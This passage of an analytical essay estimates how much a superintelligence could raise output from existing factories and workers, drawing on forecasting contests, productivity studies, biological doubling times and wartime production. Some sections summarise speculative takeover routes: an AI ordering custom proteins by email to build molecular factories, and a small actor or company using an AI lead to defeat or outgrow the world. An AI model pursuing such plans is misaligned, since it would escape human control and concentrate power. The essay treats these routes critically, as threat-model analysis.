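Most of the progress in chess programs has come from more computing power, which Thompson and colleagues find explains 88 per cent of the variation in the programs' strength. Everything else, including better algorithms, accounts for the other 12 per cent. But a better algorithm can still replace a great deal of computing. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess algorithm could have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop computer from 1994. That is a very large multiplier on existing hardware, but it doesn't carry over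 directly to machine tools, because a chess computer only has to calculate.

### Limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they make any forecast useless. If the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, an error of 0.1 degrees today becomes 3 degrees in about ten days. Instruments ten times as precise would delay this by just under seven days, and instruments a million times as precise by about forty. The useful range of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Better reasoning can correct a bad weather model, but it can't recover details that no instrument recorded.

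Human affairs may have similar limits. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that social systems can be predicted only up to a limit but notes that nobody yet knows where that limit is. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already near it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

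Recent forecasting contests have begun to test this. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter, but the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

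By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. We would see parity whether AI had reached a real ceiling or was passing the human level on its way up. In July, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had proposed using the next year or two to find out which was true.

In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that reliably beat the market price it was given with the question. Market prices already combine many people's knowledge, so they may be near the limit of forecasting accuracy, or the forecasters may not be good enough yet.

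Cheap forecasts are useful even if their accuracy has a ceiling. Alexander got a forecast from an AI system in five minutes for $8, while a human team would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars. At that price, a factory could forecast the wear on every bearing. The benefit counts towards m if the baseline is today's managers, but not if it is human-level AI, which would provide the same forecasts.

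Another of Alexander's examples shows why a large multiplier on a small stake may not extend to a whole economy. The founder of a forecasting company told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million, about 57,000 times as much, in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

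Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a limit on how well AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which the language model GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive in debates than humans were. People lose very little by conceding a point in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test this prediction. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a superintelligence would still have to pay the gearbox workers for extra effort, as any other manager would.

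A factory can often run well without better predictions. A manager who doesn't know which pump will fail can keep a spare, and a thermostat holds a workshop at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. Engineers also design production lines to behave predictably, so the lines avoid much of the chaos that makes weather and politics hard to forecast. The limits of prediction are therefore a stronger reason to doubt a large multiplier in financial markets, elections and wars than in factories.

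## The case for a multiplier of about 10

For Forethought's estimate of about 10, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar looked at how much more the best workers and firms produce than average ones, and asked what would happen if AI brought everyone up to that level. Few factories have both the best managers and the best workers. The average gearbox factory may be well behind the best one in the country, even if the best already gets nearly everything out of its machines that thinking can add, as people who expect a multiplier near 2 suppose.

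This estimate of about 10 seems to be the only published one that builds the multiplier from separate parts. The derivation takes up a few lines and some footnotes, and its authors say they are unsure how large the gains would be. The estimate's main attraction is that some people already perform at the level it assumes, mostly without new technology.

### Directing people with AI

In Forethought's scenario, manual workers wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches and advises them as they work. In the gearbox factory, it might hear a cutting tool begin to chatter and tell the operator to slow the feed. Using recordings from every bench, it could also find the fastest way to set up a machine and teach it to everyone. On a large construction site, it could follow all the crews at once and send the crane elsewhere when the concrete is late.

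Foremen and industrial engineers do some of this now, but no firm can afford an expert beside each worker all day. Much of the gain would therefore come from plentiful competent advice rather than from advice that no human could give.

AI assistants for customer support already work a little like this. They learn the habits of the most productive agents, including unwritten tricks, and pass them on to newer staff. *AI’s most important number has never been measured* points out that this kind of gain comes from narrowing the gap between workers, which can only happen once. Forethought also treats the tenfold increase as a one-time gain, spread over a few years.

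### Where the factors come from

The estimate has three factors.

| Source of gain | Comparison | Range before rounding | Factor used |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | Best workers against the mean | 1.6 to 1.9 | 2 |
| Better-run firms | Top firms against the mean | 1.7 to 3.7 | 3 |
| More manual workers | Office workers move into physical jobs | none given | 2 |
| All three together | | | 12, rounded to 10 |

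The worker factor comes from studies of how much output varies between people in mostly manual jobs. In one, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 20 per cent of average output. If output follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), a worker three standard deviations above the mean is the best of about 740 and produces 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9. Forethought also mentions that US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, though wages depend on much besides output.

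For firms, Davidson and Hadshar went up only two standard deviations, which gave between 1.7 and 3.7, depending on the study. They stopped at two because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not its equipment. This limit is sensible for estimating m, since a lead that comes from better machines doesn't show how much a firm could gain by using its existing machines better. But the limit may not be strict enough, because even at two standard deviations some of the lead probably comes from equipment.

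The figure of 3 is also towards the high end. Binder's figures for the spread between plants imply a gain of roughly 1.9 times at two standard deviations. He assumes AI closes only a third of that spread, while Forethought assumes the average firm moves all the way to the top. This difference explains much of the gap between his m of about 1.2 and Forethought's factor of 3.

The last factor of 2 comes from assuming, without a derivation, that former office workers double the manual workforce. One commenter on the note doubted this, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers would rather live on benefits than work in a factory.

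### What is left under the strict definition

Only the worker and firm factors count towards m, and together they give 6. Without the rounding, the lowest figures give 1.6 × 1.7 = 2.7, the highest give 1.9 × 3.7 = 7.0, and the midpoints give about 4.7. Davidson and Hadshar rounded up partly to allow for AI making people more productive than today's best workers. This is reasonable, but the increase from 4.7 to 6 is a judgement rather than a measurement.

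The two remaining factors may also overlap. Suppose the best firms produce three times the average, and their workers are 1.5 times as good as other firms' workers. Better organisation then accounts for only a factor of 2. If AI has already doubled output by making everyone as good as the best workers, the total gain is 2 × 2 = 4, because multiplying 2 by 3 would count the better workers twice. The size of the overlap depends on whether the studies of firms adjusted for staff skill.

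Faster workers also can't speed up a machine that runs at a fixed rate. If a machine tool spends half of each cycle cutting and the other half waiting for its operator, an operator who works twice as fast raises output by only a third. Steel mills and chemical plants may gain even less, because they mostly run day and night already. The same commenter thought a tenfold increase in today's products infeasible for this reason and because it would need far more material, but thought a tenfold gain possible if factories switched from cars to more valuable products such as robots. That would raise m if output is measured by market value, but not if it is measured in tonnes.

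Forethought's own appendix uses only 2 to 4 for the effect of better direction on doubling time, because Davidson and Hadshar considered a factor of 6 aggressive given how hard it is to build new factories quickly. This looks like a retreat from 6, but building delays can explain most of it. If capital doubles every two years without delays, and new capacity takes half a year to come into use, the one-industry equation used earlier for building delays becomes

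g = 0.347 m e^(−0.5g)

Raising m from 1 to 6 then cuts the doubling time from 2.3 years to about seven months, a factor of 3.9. With a one-year delay, the factor is 3.3. Working backwards from the appendix, we find that with a half-year delay, m must be about 2.3 to 6.3 to shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. The unrounded factors give a similar range, 2.7 to 7.0.

### Are some manual workers far better than the rest?

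The worker factor depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, in which the best performers are not very far ahead. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few people produce many times the average. Davidson and Hadshar used a figure from such a distribution elsewhere in the note, when they estimated what a well-directed humanoid robot could earn. In the study they cited, which measured performance in dollars, workers one, two and three standard deviations up were 2, 7 and 25 times as productive as the median. They used only the 2 but said the true factor could be higher. If we replace the 2 in the estimate for human workers with 25, better workers and better firms together give 75 instead of 6.

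The researcher David Manheim objected that assuming a normal distribution practically decides the answer. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that the studies he had seen usually found normal distributions, even when they measured output objectively. He agreed that the true spread could be larger, because a good worker may also help in ways nobody measures, such as raising the team's morale. Manheim answered that the problem is the choice of measure. He said that cooks differ little in how many dishes they prepare, and scientists in how many papers they co-author, but results such as profits and citations have fat tails. He thought manual workers might vary far more in consistency, quality and the ability to scale up than in the number of items they produce.

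The research on simple jobs mostly supports Todd. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found standard deviations of about 19 per cent of mean output in simple jobs, 32 per cent in moderately complex ones and 48 per cent in highly complex ones, excluding sales jobs. A worker three standard deviations above the mean would therefore produce about 1.6 times the average in simple jobs and 2.0 times in moderately complex ones, close to Forethought's range. These figures describe everyone who might apply, because Hunter and colleagues corrected for employers turning away the weakest applicants. People already in these jobs probably differ less, and so have less to gain.

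Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* uses these results in a wider review and calculates that the best worker in a thousand produces 1.6 times as much as the median worker in jobs such as mail carrier and 2.0 times as much in jobs such as cook. It also puts the top 1 per cent's share of total output at 3.0 per cent in the simple jobs and 3.7 per cent in the moderately complex ones, and 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) gives 3 to 4 per cent for regular jobs. These shares are almost certainly twice as large as they should be, because a normal distribution with the spreads that Hunter and colleagues found gives only 1.5 and 1.8 per cent. If the published shares were right, the top 1 per cent would be three to four times as productive as the average, which would roughly double Forethought's worker factor.

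But Manheim is right that the measure matters. In *Cumulative Advantage*, Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) collected 229 datasets on individual output, from assembly work to film-making. They found that fat tails are less likely where the job limits how much one person can produce. Some of their data show how much the best person in a group exceeded the average.

| Job and measure | People | Mean | Best | Best divided by mean |
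|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical-fixture assemblers, output | 40 | 70.5 | 110 | 1.6 |
| Wirers, output | 35 | 67.7 | 120 | 1.8 |
| Call centre staff, calls per hour | 219 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| The same call centre staff, revenue per hour | 219 | 124 | 572 | 4.6 |
| University fundraisers, money raised | 101 | 2,329 | 21,500 | 9.2 |

Callers at the same call centre differ little in how many calls they make but widely in how much revenue they bring in. A caller can only make so many calls in an hour, but a large sale need not take longer than a small one.

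AI probably could not bring everyone up to the top of the revenue column. Some of the spread is luck, such as happening to reach a rich donor. As 80,000 Hours notes, a lottery also has very unequal results, although every ticket had the same chance. Some of the spread may also come from fundraisers getting donations that their colleagues would otherwise have got. Using data on 824,924 workers, Joo, Aguinis and colleagues found in *HRM’s financial value from obtaining more star performers* that human resource management adds more financial value when it brings in more stars. But a firm can hire its stars from other firms, while raising the output of a whole economy would require AI to turn ordinary workers into stars.

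Quality is a better argument for a large worker factor, because small differences in skill can compound. If a product needs a hundred steps and one mistake ruins it, workers who get each step right 99 per cent of the time finish 37 per cent of products correctly. Workers who get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time finish 90 per cent, about 2.5 times as many. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The gain is large only if the factory now scraps much of what it makes. If 95 per cent of its gearboxes already pass inspection, perfect work would raise the number of good gearboxes by only about 5 per cent.

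When asked, Manheim said he had no evidence of fat tails among manual workers and didn't expect the usual statistics to show them. A worker factor somewhat below 2 therefore seems more likely than one of 25 for steady production of ordinary goods. The case for a larger factor is stronger for new or very complicated products, where most attempts still fail.

### The choice of the United States

Davidson and Hadshar compared workers who do similar jobs in the same industry, mainly in rich countries. A commenter asked why the gains from AI should be limited to the differences between such workers, since a company could hire low-skilled workers cheaply in India, train and direct them with AI, and make a fortune. The gain across all countries might then exceed a factor of 10. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that their figure makes most sense for the United States and might be too low elsewhere, but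 added that worker skill may not be what limits output in poorer countries.

A worldwide estimate of m would probably rise less than this suggests. Workers in poor countries produce less partly because they have fewer machines, worse roads and less reliable electricity, all of which belong to K and stay fixed. The places with the most room for better direction also tend to have the least equipment. For example, if AI tripled the output of every workshop that relies on hand tools, world production of gearboxes would rise only slightly.

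### Whether people could and would follow

Workers would still have to carry out an AI's instructions themselves, and the best assembler in 740 probably has unusually quick hands and years of practice as well as good methods. One commenter on the note objected that micromanagement can't make a person skilled at a physical task, because muscle memory takes time to build and a superintelligence would keep changing the process. One author also doubted that workers who are unproductive today would reach the top 0.1 per cent even with ideal coaching. If coaching moved the average worker up by one standard deviation instead of three, the worker factor would be 1.2 or 1.3. With a firm factor of 3, m would then be a little under 4.

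People might also refuse such direction. Forethought expects the speed of adoption to depend on regulation and how well people adapt, and Davidson and Hadshar say they are not claiming this would be good, since it could take away some of people's freedom. Many workers would object to a camera that records their every movement. They may also know things the AI needs, such as which screw to tighten before starting an old machine, and they have little reason to share them with a system that might replace them.

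On an assembly line, a few workers could make a large difference to how much AI raises output. Aguinis and colleagues point out that a traditional line can only go as fast as its slowest worker. If the AI helps that person speed up, the whole line produces more, even though average skill has hardly changed. If that person refuses to use it, improvements at every other station may add nothing.

### How clever is the AI in this estimate?

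When another commenter complained that the note underrated superintelligence, Davidson replied that the note assumes only abundant AI labour at the level of top humans. The note is not entirely consistent on this, because its appendix describes the AI in charge as superhumanly smart. But its numbers fit his reply, since they come almost entirely from what the best people and firms already do.

For a superintelligence, the estimate is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best guess, as long as workers cooperate and the two factors don't overlap much. It leaves out gains from redesigning products to need less machining, and from any faster learning a superintelligence might achieve with each unit it builds. But it is a lower bound only relative to today's management. If the baseline is the same economy under human-level AI, it already includes nearly all of the sixfold gain. Forethought's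 factors then give an m of about 1, plus whatever a superintelligence can add beyond the best human practice.

The note does not estimate that addition. In the comments, one of its authors conceded that a superintelligence might, over some years, discover ways of organising companies that raise output more than a hundredfold.

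## The case for a multiplier of 100 or more

A hundredfold gain from better-organised companies would count towards the multiplier on existing hardware, but people who expect very large gains seldom base their case on this. They mostly expect the gains to come from new hardware, with a superintelligence replacing today's machines with far better ones. Kokotajlo, who holds this view, guesses that superintelligence would speed up the first conversion of today's economy only about fivefold.

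### More light from the same energy

Sunlight, iron and coal are no better than they were in 1800, but people get far more out of them because they know more. Lighting is a good example because the product has hardly changed. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus worked out how many lumens (the unit of visible light) various lamps had given per watt of power. The table adds a typical LED bulb to his figures.

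| Light source | Lumens per watt | Gain over the candle |
|---|---|---|
| Tallow candle, 1800 | 0.076 | 1 |
| Edison's carbon-filament lamp, 1883 | 2.6 | 34 |
| Tungsten-filament lamp, 1920 | 11.8 | 155 |
| Tungsten-filament lamp, 1990 | 14.2 | 190 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68 | 900 |
| LED bulb, today | about 100 | 1,300 |

The figures for electric lamps leave out the energy lost at the power station, which is often more than half the energy in the fuel. Per unit of fuel, the gain since the candle is therefore nearer 500 than 1,300.

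Nearly all of this gain came from new kinds of lamp, over about two centuries. But people could also get more light from a candle they already had by trimming its wick, because a candle dims as the wick chars. In the 1790s the physicist Count Rumford found that an untrimmed tallow candle fell to 39 per cent of its full brightness after 11 minutes, 23 per cent after 19 and 16 per cent after 29. It averaged about 42 per cent over that half hour, so keeping the wick trimmed gave a household about 2.4 times as much light the same evening. The history of lighting therefore supports a multiplier of several hundred on new hardware and about 2 on existing hardware.

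A superintelligence couldn't repeat this gain in lighting. No lamp can produce much more than 300 lumens of white light per watt, so a superintelligence could make LED bulbs at most about three times as efficient. It could make larger gains in technologies that are still as far from their physical limits as candles were. These probably include factories that copy themselves without human help, since nobody has built one yet.

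### From car factories to robots

The first better machines would have to come out of today's factories. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI companies to automate their own research first, so most people outside them will still be doing their ordinary jobs when superintelligence arrives. To make more money or gain military strength, its owners will then need machines that can act in the physical world. He expects them to buy car factories or form partnerships with carmakers, and to convert the plants to make robots, because robots and cars probably need similar parts and materials. Many of these robots would not look human. There would be mining and construction robots, driverless vehicles and factory robots, along with machine tools and ore-processing equipment, and together these could build more factories. Meanwhile, millions of people would work for the AI companies under a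 superintelligence's direction.

AI 2027 guesses that superintelligence would convert industry about five times faster than economies at war have. Kokotajlo, a co-author, reasons that the best people in a field are often far ahead of the merely very good, which suggests that even the best are not close to a limit. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the others. These figures compare speeds of conversion, not outputs, but they are the closest Kokotajlo comes to giving a multiplier on existing hardware.

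The inference is shaky because a wide spread of ability shows that most people are far from the limit, but is little evidence of how far the leader is from it. Kokotajlo's example is SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has moved several times faster than its rivals. But SpaceX also designed new rockets, so part of its lead came from new hardware.

Wartime growth also looks much larger in one product than in a whole economy. American factories made about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944, nearly fifty times as many, while total US output roughly doubled. Most of the increase in aircraft came from building new plants and moving workers, metal and machines out of other industries. Converting car factories could likewise greatly increase robot output without raising m much, unless the robots are worth far more than the cars.

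In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If each weighs roughly as much as twenty humanoid robots, the same total weight of robots would be about 1.8 billion a year.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives a far lower near-term ceiling. Robot output can't rise much above its present trend until new factories open. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the compact gearboxes in a robot's joints, and their supply limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is about thirty times current output, but only 1/3,600 of the estimate by weight. Epoch AI expects the ceiling to rise over the coming years as suppliers respond. A superintelligence might raise it sooner by designing joints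 that don't need such gears, and that gain would again come from new hardware.

Kokotajlo's reply to such objections is that wartime economies had shortages too, and people overcame them. The wartime pace already includes those delays, so he multiplies it by five without deducting more for shortages. He has also looked into minerals that critics suggested would run short and found none scarce enough to change his forecast.

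### How fast living things double

Kokotajlo bases his much larger numbers on biology. Grass doubles every few weeks on little more than sun and water, and algae double in a few hours, so he thinks a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks and possibly every few hours. Forethought looks at organisms with brains, which can respond to their surroundings, and finds rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. The automated economy that Binder describes doubles about once a year. Dividing a year by an organism's doubling time gives the growth multiplier for machines that double as fast.

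| Organism | Doubling time | Multiplier on a one-year baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 6 weeks | 9 |
| Grass | 3 weeks (for "a few weeks") | 17 |
| Fruit flies | 2 days (for "days") | 180 |
| Algae | 6 hours (for "a few hours") | 1,500 |

Only the flies and the algae exceed 100. Binder's energy limit of ten days to a month, which excludes advanced nanotechnology, allows a multiplier of roughly 12 to 36. Growth at a hundred times the baseline rate therefore seems to require machines that work much more like small organisms than like present factories. All of these figures are for new hardware, because better management alone could not make an existing steel mill double in two days.

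Animals are also too favorable a comparison, because a fruit fly eats food that something else grew, while a self-copying economy has to make its own inputs. Plants are a fairer comparison. A commenter on Forethought's note cited duckweed, a small floating plant that can double in a day or two, as evidence that solar-powered machines could gather the energy to copy themselves in less than a year. But duckweed is more than 90% water, and steel and silicon take far more energy per kilogram to make.

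A machine that doubles quickly would still have to make everything else an economy needs. Forethought grants that fruit flies, which breed quickly, may be unable to rebuild an economy because they are weak and can't follow arbitrary instructions. Nobody knows how to program a fly's brain the way engineers can program any computer chip.

Another commenter proposed getting round this by starting with 1,000 engineered insects of one milligram each, which double every two days. After fifty doublings, or 100 days, they would weigh as much as 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms. The insects would then merge into large working animals through a kind of metamorphosis. One of the note's authors replied that metamorphosis seems to change a single organism, and that combining millions of them would be a big jump. Food is also a problem, because even if the insects wasted nothing, the last doubling alone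 would take half a trillion kilograms of food in two days, about a twentieth of the weight of the world's yearly crop harvest.

A third commenter thought that designing such creatures would already require a superintelligent understanding of biology. This is a weak objection to a high multiplier, since m assumes a superintelligence, but the design might still take many rounds of experiment.

Some critics thought Forethought's estimates were too slow. One asked why the note called biological doubling times an upper bound, when evolution need not have produced the fastest possible design and nobody treats the cheetah's speed as a limit for robots. The author agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, and said the true limit might be faster, because engineers may outdo evolution, or slower, because flies may be too simple for the job.

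### Machines on the scale of molecules

Small machines can copy themselves faster because they can handle their own mass in less time, an effect the engineer K. Eric Drexler analysed in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). A robot arm of length L whose tip moves at speed v makes about v/L strokes a second. If we shrink every part in proportion and keep v the same, each stroke still moves the same fraction of the arm's own mass. The time the arm needs to handle its own mass is therefore proportional to L, so an arm a hundred times shorter does it a hundred times as fast.

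Living things gain less from being small, because their generation times rise roughly with the fourth root of body mass. A 300-gram rat weighs 300,000 times as much as a one-milligram fly, so its doubling time should be about 23 times as long, which is close to the actual ratio of 21. By this rule, an organism must be a hundred million times lighter to reproduce a hundred times faster.

Nobody has built a general-purpose factory on the scale of molecules, so a superintelligence would have to build the first one with today's tools. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a possible route. Once an AI is clever enough to predict how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make custom proteins, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses these proteins to build molecular factories more advanced than the ribosomes that make proteins in cells.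 It then uses the factories to make nanotechnology and much faster computers.

This route would give a multiplier above 100 on existing hardware, though only if we measure output by value or by success at a goal. The laboratory's machines would make no more protein than before, but the protein would be worth far more. The gain would apply to a few laboratories, not to the machine tools in a gearbox factory.

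Yudkowsky was mainly interested in how much an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He compared this with a nuclear reactor, whose behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The first reactor, in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

In the AI equivalent of k below 1, intelligence grows only with the logarithm of the effort put into it. An AI that spends 1,000 units of effort on improving itself then gains about 6.908 units. Reinvesting that gain raises the total effort to about 1,006.9 but the gain to only about 6.915, so the process stops almost at once. Yudkowsky doubted that returns diminish this fast. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. An AI could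 also enlarge and speed up its own mind, which people have never been able to do with their brains.

If Yudkowsky is right about this, AI could become extremely clever very quickly. To produce a large multiplier, it would still need a way to turn that intelligence into better machines. AI systems have since become good at predicting protein structures, an early step in his scenario, and no molecular factories have followed. This doesn't refute him, because present systems are much weaker than the AI he imagined, but predicting protein structures was evidently not the only obstacle.

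In an exchange on LessWrong, Kokotajlo gave a chance of between 5 and 50 per cent that a large number of superintelligences could build something like nanobots in under three months. They would work out the theory first, then run only the experiments needed to settle the remaining unknowns, in perhaps thousands of laboratories at once. The extra laboratories would save time only for experiments that don't depend on each other's results.

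### How long the new hardware takes

A multiplier of 100 on new hardware could arrive in two years or in fifty. Forethought's figures allow a rough estimate for the case in which robots improve through practice in making them. It expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, the time needed for seven such increases, or a 128-fold gain, is

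n (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/64) ≈ 2n years

This is two years if n is 1, six if n is 3, and ten if n is 5. The early doublings take most of that time, while the machines are still close to today's. Building delays would lengthen the time, and a superintelligence that learned more than people do from each robot might shorten it.

The slowest case might never reach 100. Forethought estimates that a twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had built when it wrote the note. The number of robots could therefore double thirty times. If n is 5, the growth rate can double only six times before the energy runs out, a 64-fold increase.

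Kokotajlo expects a faster start. In the scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the transformation would take as long as a year because regulation, lobbying and slow human habits would hold things back "enormously". In another forum exchange, he guessed that a robot economy comparable to grass would take a year or two. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* is less specific, but it also forecasts that superintelligence will solve robotics and make great advances in other sciences within years, and that an industrial explosion will follow.

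The difference from Forethought is smaller than these dates suggest. Kokotajlo described the note's picture as similar to his own in both outline and numbers, though with events going perhaps two to four times slower than in AI 2027.

In a 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median date for the full automation of AI research had moved to the end of 2028. Also in 2026, his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The economy still grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and the world economy becomes about 200 times larger during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months on average.

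In the mid-2030s, the countries in the scenario pause AI at about the level of top human experts, though it is cheaper and faster than they are, and limit growth to one doubling a year. The 200-fold increase happens without a superintelligence, so it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would have a multiplier of 200. That growth rate also makes delay important, because if a superintelligence took ten years to redesign the machines, the economy would already have grown a thousandfold by the time the hundredfold gain arrived.

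### Leads in military technology

Wars offer another kind of evidence, if output is measured as success against an opponent. Kokotajlo argues that during the past century, a lead of 20 or perhaps 40 years in military technology could have let a country as small as Israel defeat the United States. If AI makes progress a hundred times as fast, a six-month lead is equivalent to a 50-year lead at the earlier pace. A small country or even a single company might then defeat the rest of the world, or simply outgrow it.

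The United States has about 35 times as many people as Israel. If a country's strength is its numbers multiplied by the quality of its weapons, the smaller side needs weapons 35 times as good to match the larger. Under Lanchester's square law, a standard model of combat, strength rises with the square of numbers but only in proportion to quality, so the smaller side needs weapons about 1,200 times as good. Kokotajlo's judgement about Israel therefore implies a multiplier between 35 and 1,200, but no such war has tested it.

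In the Gulf War of 1991, the two sides had armies of roughly similar size. The American-led coalition lost a few hundred dead, while estimates of Iraqi military deaths run from a few thousand to tens of thousands, very roughly 10 to 100 times as many. Many Iraqi tanks were a generation or more older than the coalition's. But the political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that technology alone can't explain the result, because Iraqi troops were badly trained and made mistakes that exposed them to the coalition's weapons. Better training gets more out of existing hardware, whereas the coalition's stealth aircraft and guided bombs were new hardware that had taken decades to develop.

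A lead in AI also has to become a lead in weapons before rivals catch up. Kokotajlo's opponent in the LessWrong exchange gave the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML keeps some of its knowledge on offline computers and in its employees' heads, and it could refuse to deal with the leading AI company and wait six months for the second-placed one. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. His opponent replied that even with the suppliers' help, replacing ASML's factories would take many months, which could use up a six-month lead.

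## How much output is lost to poor management and allocation

The cases for a multiplier near 2 and for one of about 10 differ mainly over how much more the average firm could make with the machines and workers it has. Economists can partly settle this because they have measured how much productivity varies among plants in the same industry, how much consultants improve it, and how much output an economy loses when machines and workers are in the wrong firms.

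### Differences between plants

Two factories with the same machines, staff and materials seldom make the same amount. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. In China and India, the ratio is over 5.

The multiplier is smaller than the ratio of 1.92 because most plants are already well above the 10th percentile. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, the plant at the 90th percentile makes about 1.34 times as much as the average plant. Newer official figures are somewhat higher. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), which covers 86 US manufacturing industries, the plant at the 75th percentile made 1.7 times as much as the one at the 25th in 2021. On the same assumption,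 the plant at the 90th percentile makes about 1.5 times as much as the average. Syverson's ratio for China and India implies about 1.8 times.

Some plants are well above the 90th percentile. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2022) found in *Dispersion in Dispersion* that total factor productivity differs more between the 99th and 90th percentiles than between the 75th and 25th. The best plant in a hundred therefore makes about two and a half times as much as the average plant from the same inputs. If every plant could match it, m would be about 2.5 without any new methods.

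Whether every plant could match the best ones depends on why those plants are ahead. Syverson calls total factor productivity "a measure of our ignorance" because a plant's lead can come from better management, newer machines that the accounts value at the same price as older ones, more skilled staff, a good location or luck. Cunningham and colleagues found that a plant's size, age and state account for only a fraction of the differences in productivity, but they had no data on intangible investments such as software and training.

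Prices also distort productivity comparisons, because most surveys record a plant's revenue rather than its physical output. A brewery with a famous brand looks more productive than its rival even if both fill the same number of bottles. This may be one reason why the 75th-percentile drinks plant was 1.8 times as productive as the 25th in 2021, compared with 1.3 times for makers of vehicle bodies and trailers. But revenue can also understate differences in productivity, because efficient plants often charge less. Syverson notes that productivity varies even more where researchers can count physical output.

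Ready-mixed concrete is a useful check because one plant's concrete is much like another's. *Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry* (Collard-Wexler, 2007) found that the 75th-percentile plant makes 25 per cent more than the 25th-percentile plant, compared with 70 per cent more in the average industry. Collard-Wexler asks whether part of even this smaller gap is measurement error.

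The leads also fade. A plant typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its lead from one year to the next, which Syverson describes as persistent, but at that rate half the lead disappears within one and a half to three years. Good managers and good machines usually last longer than that, so some of the gap in any one year probably comes from a temporary surge in orders or errors in the data, which a superintelligence couldn't spread to other plants.

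Management seems to account for a fairly small share of the spread in productivity. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 US plants about structured management practices, such as setting targets and tracking results, and found that these practices explained about a fifth of that spread. A fifth of the logarithm of 1.92 is 0.13, so a plant that moved from poor practices to very good ones would gain about 14 per cent, with everything else unchanged. The average plant would gain about half as much.

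Two fifths of the variation in practices was between plants of the same firm. Many companies evidently have a good method in one factory and fail to copy it to the next. An AI that ran all the factories could easily copy it. But a survey captures only practices that managers can describe on a form, so other kinds of good management may account for much of the four fifths of the productivity spread that these practices don't explain.

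### Experiments in management

We can't tell from surveys whether good practices make plants productive or productive plants can afford good practices, but we can from an experiment. The best-known one took place in India between 2008 and 2011. IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* reports that researchers randomly chose some of 17 textile firms to receive free consulting advice.

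The mills were large, but many kept poor records of defects, let yarn pile up in stores and repaired looms only after they broke. The consultants had them record every defect, look for its cause each day, label the stock and maintain the looms on a schedule. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues found in *Does Management Matter?* that productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller stocks. The figure is imprecise because the study covered so few firms, and a 2010 draft by Bloom and colleagues put it at about 10 per cent.

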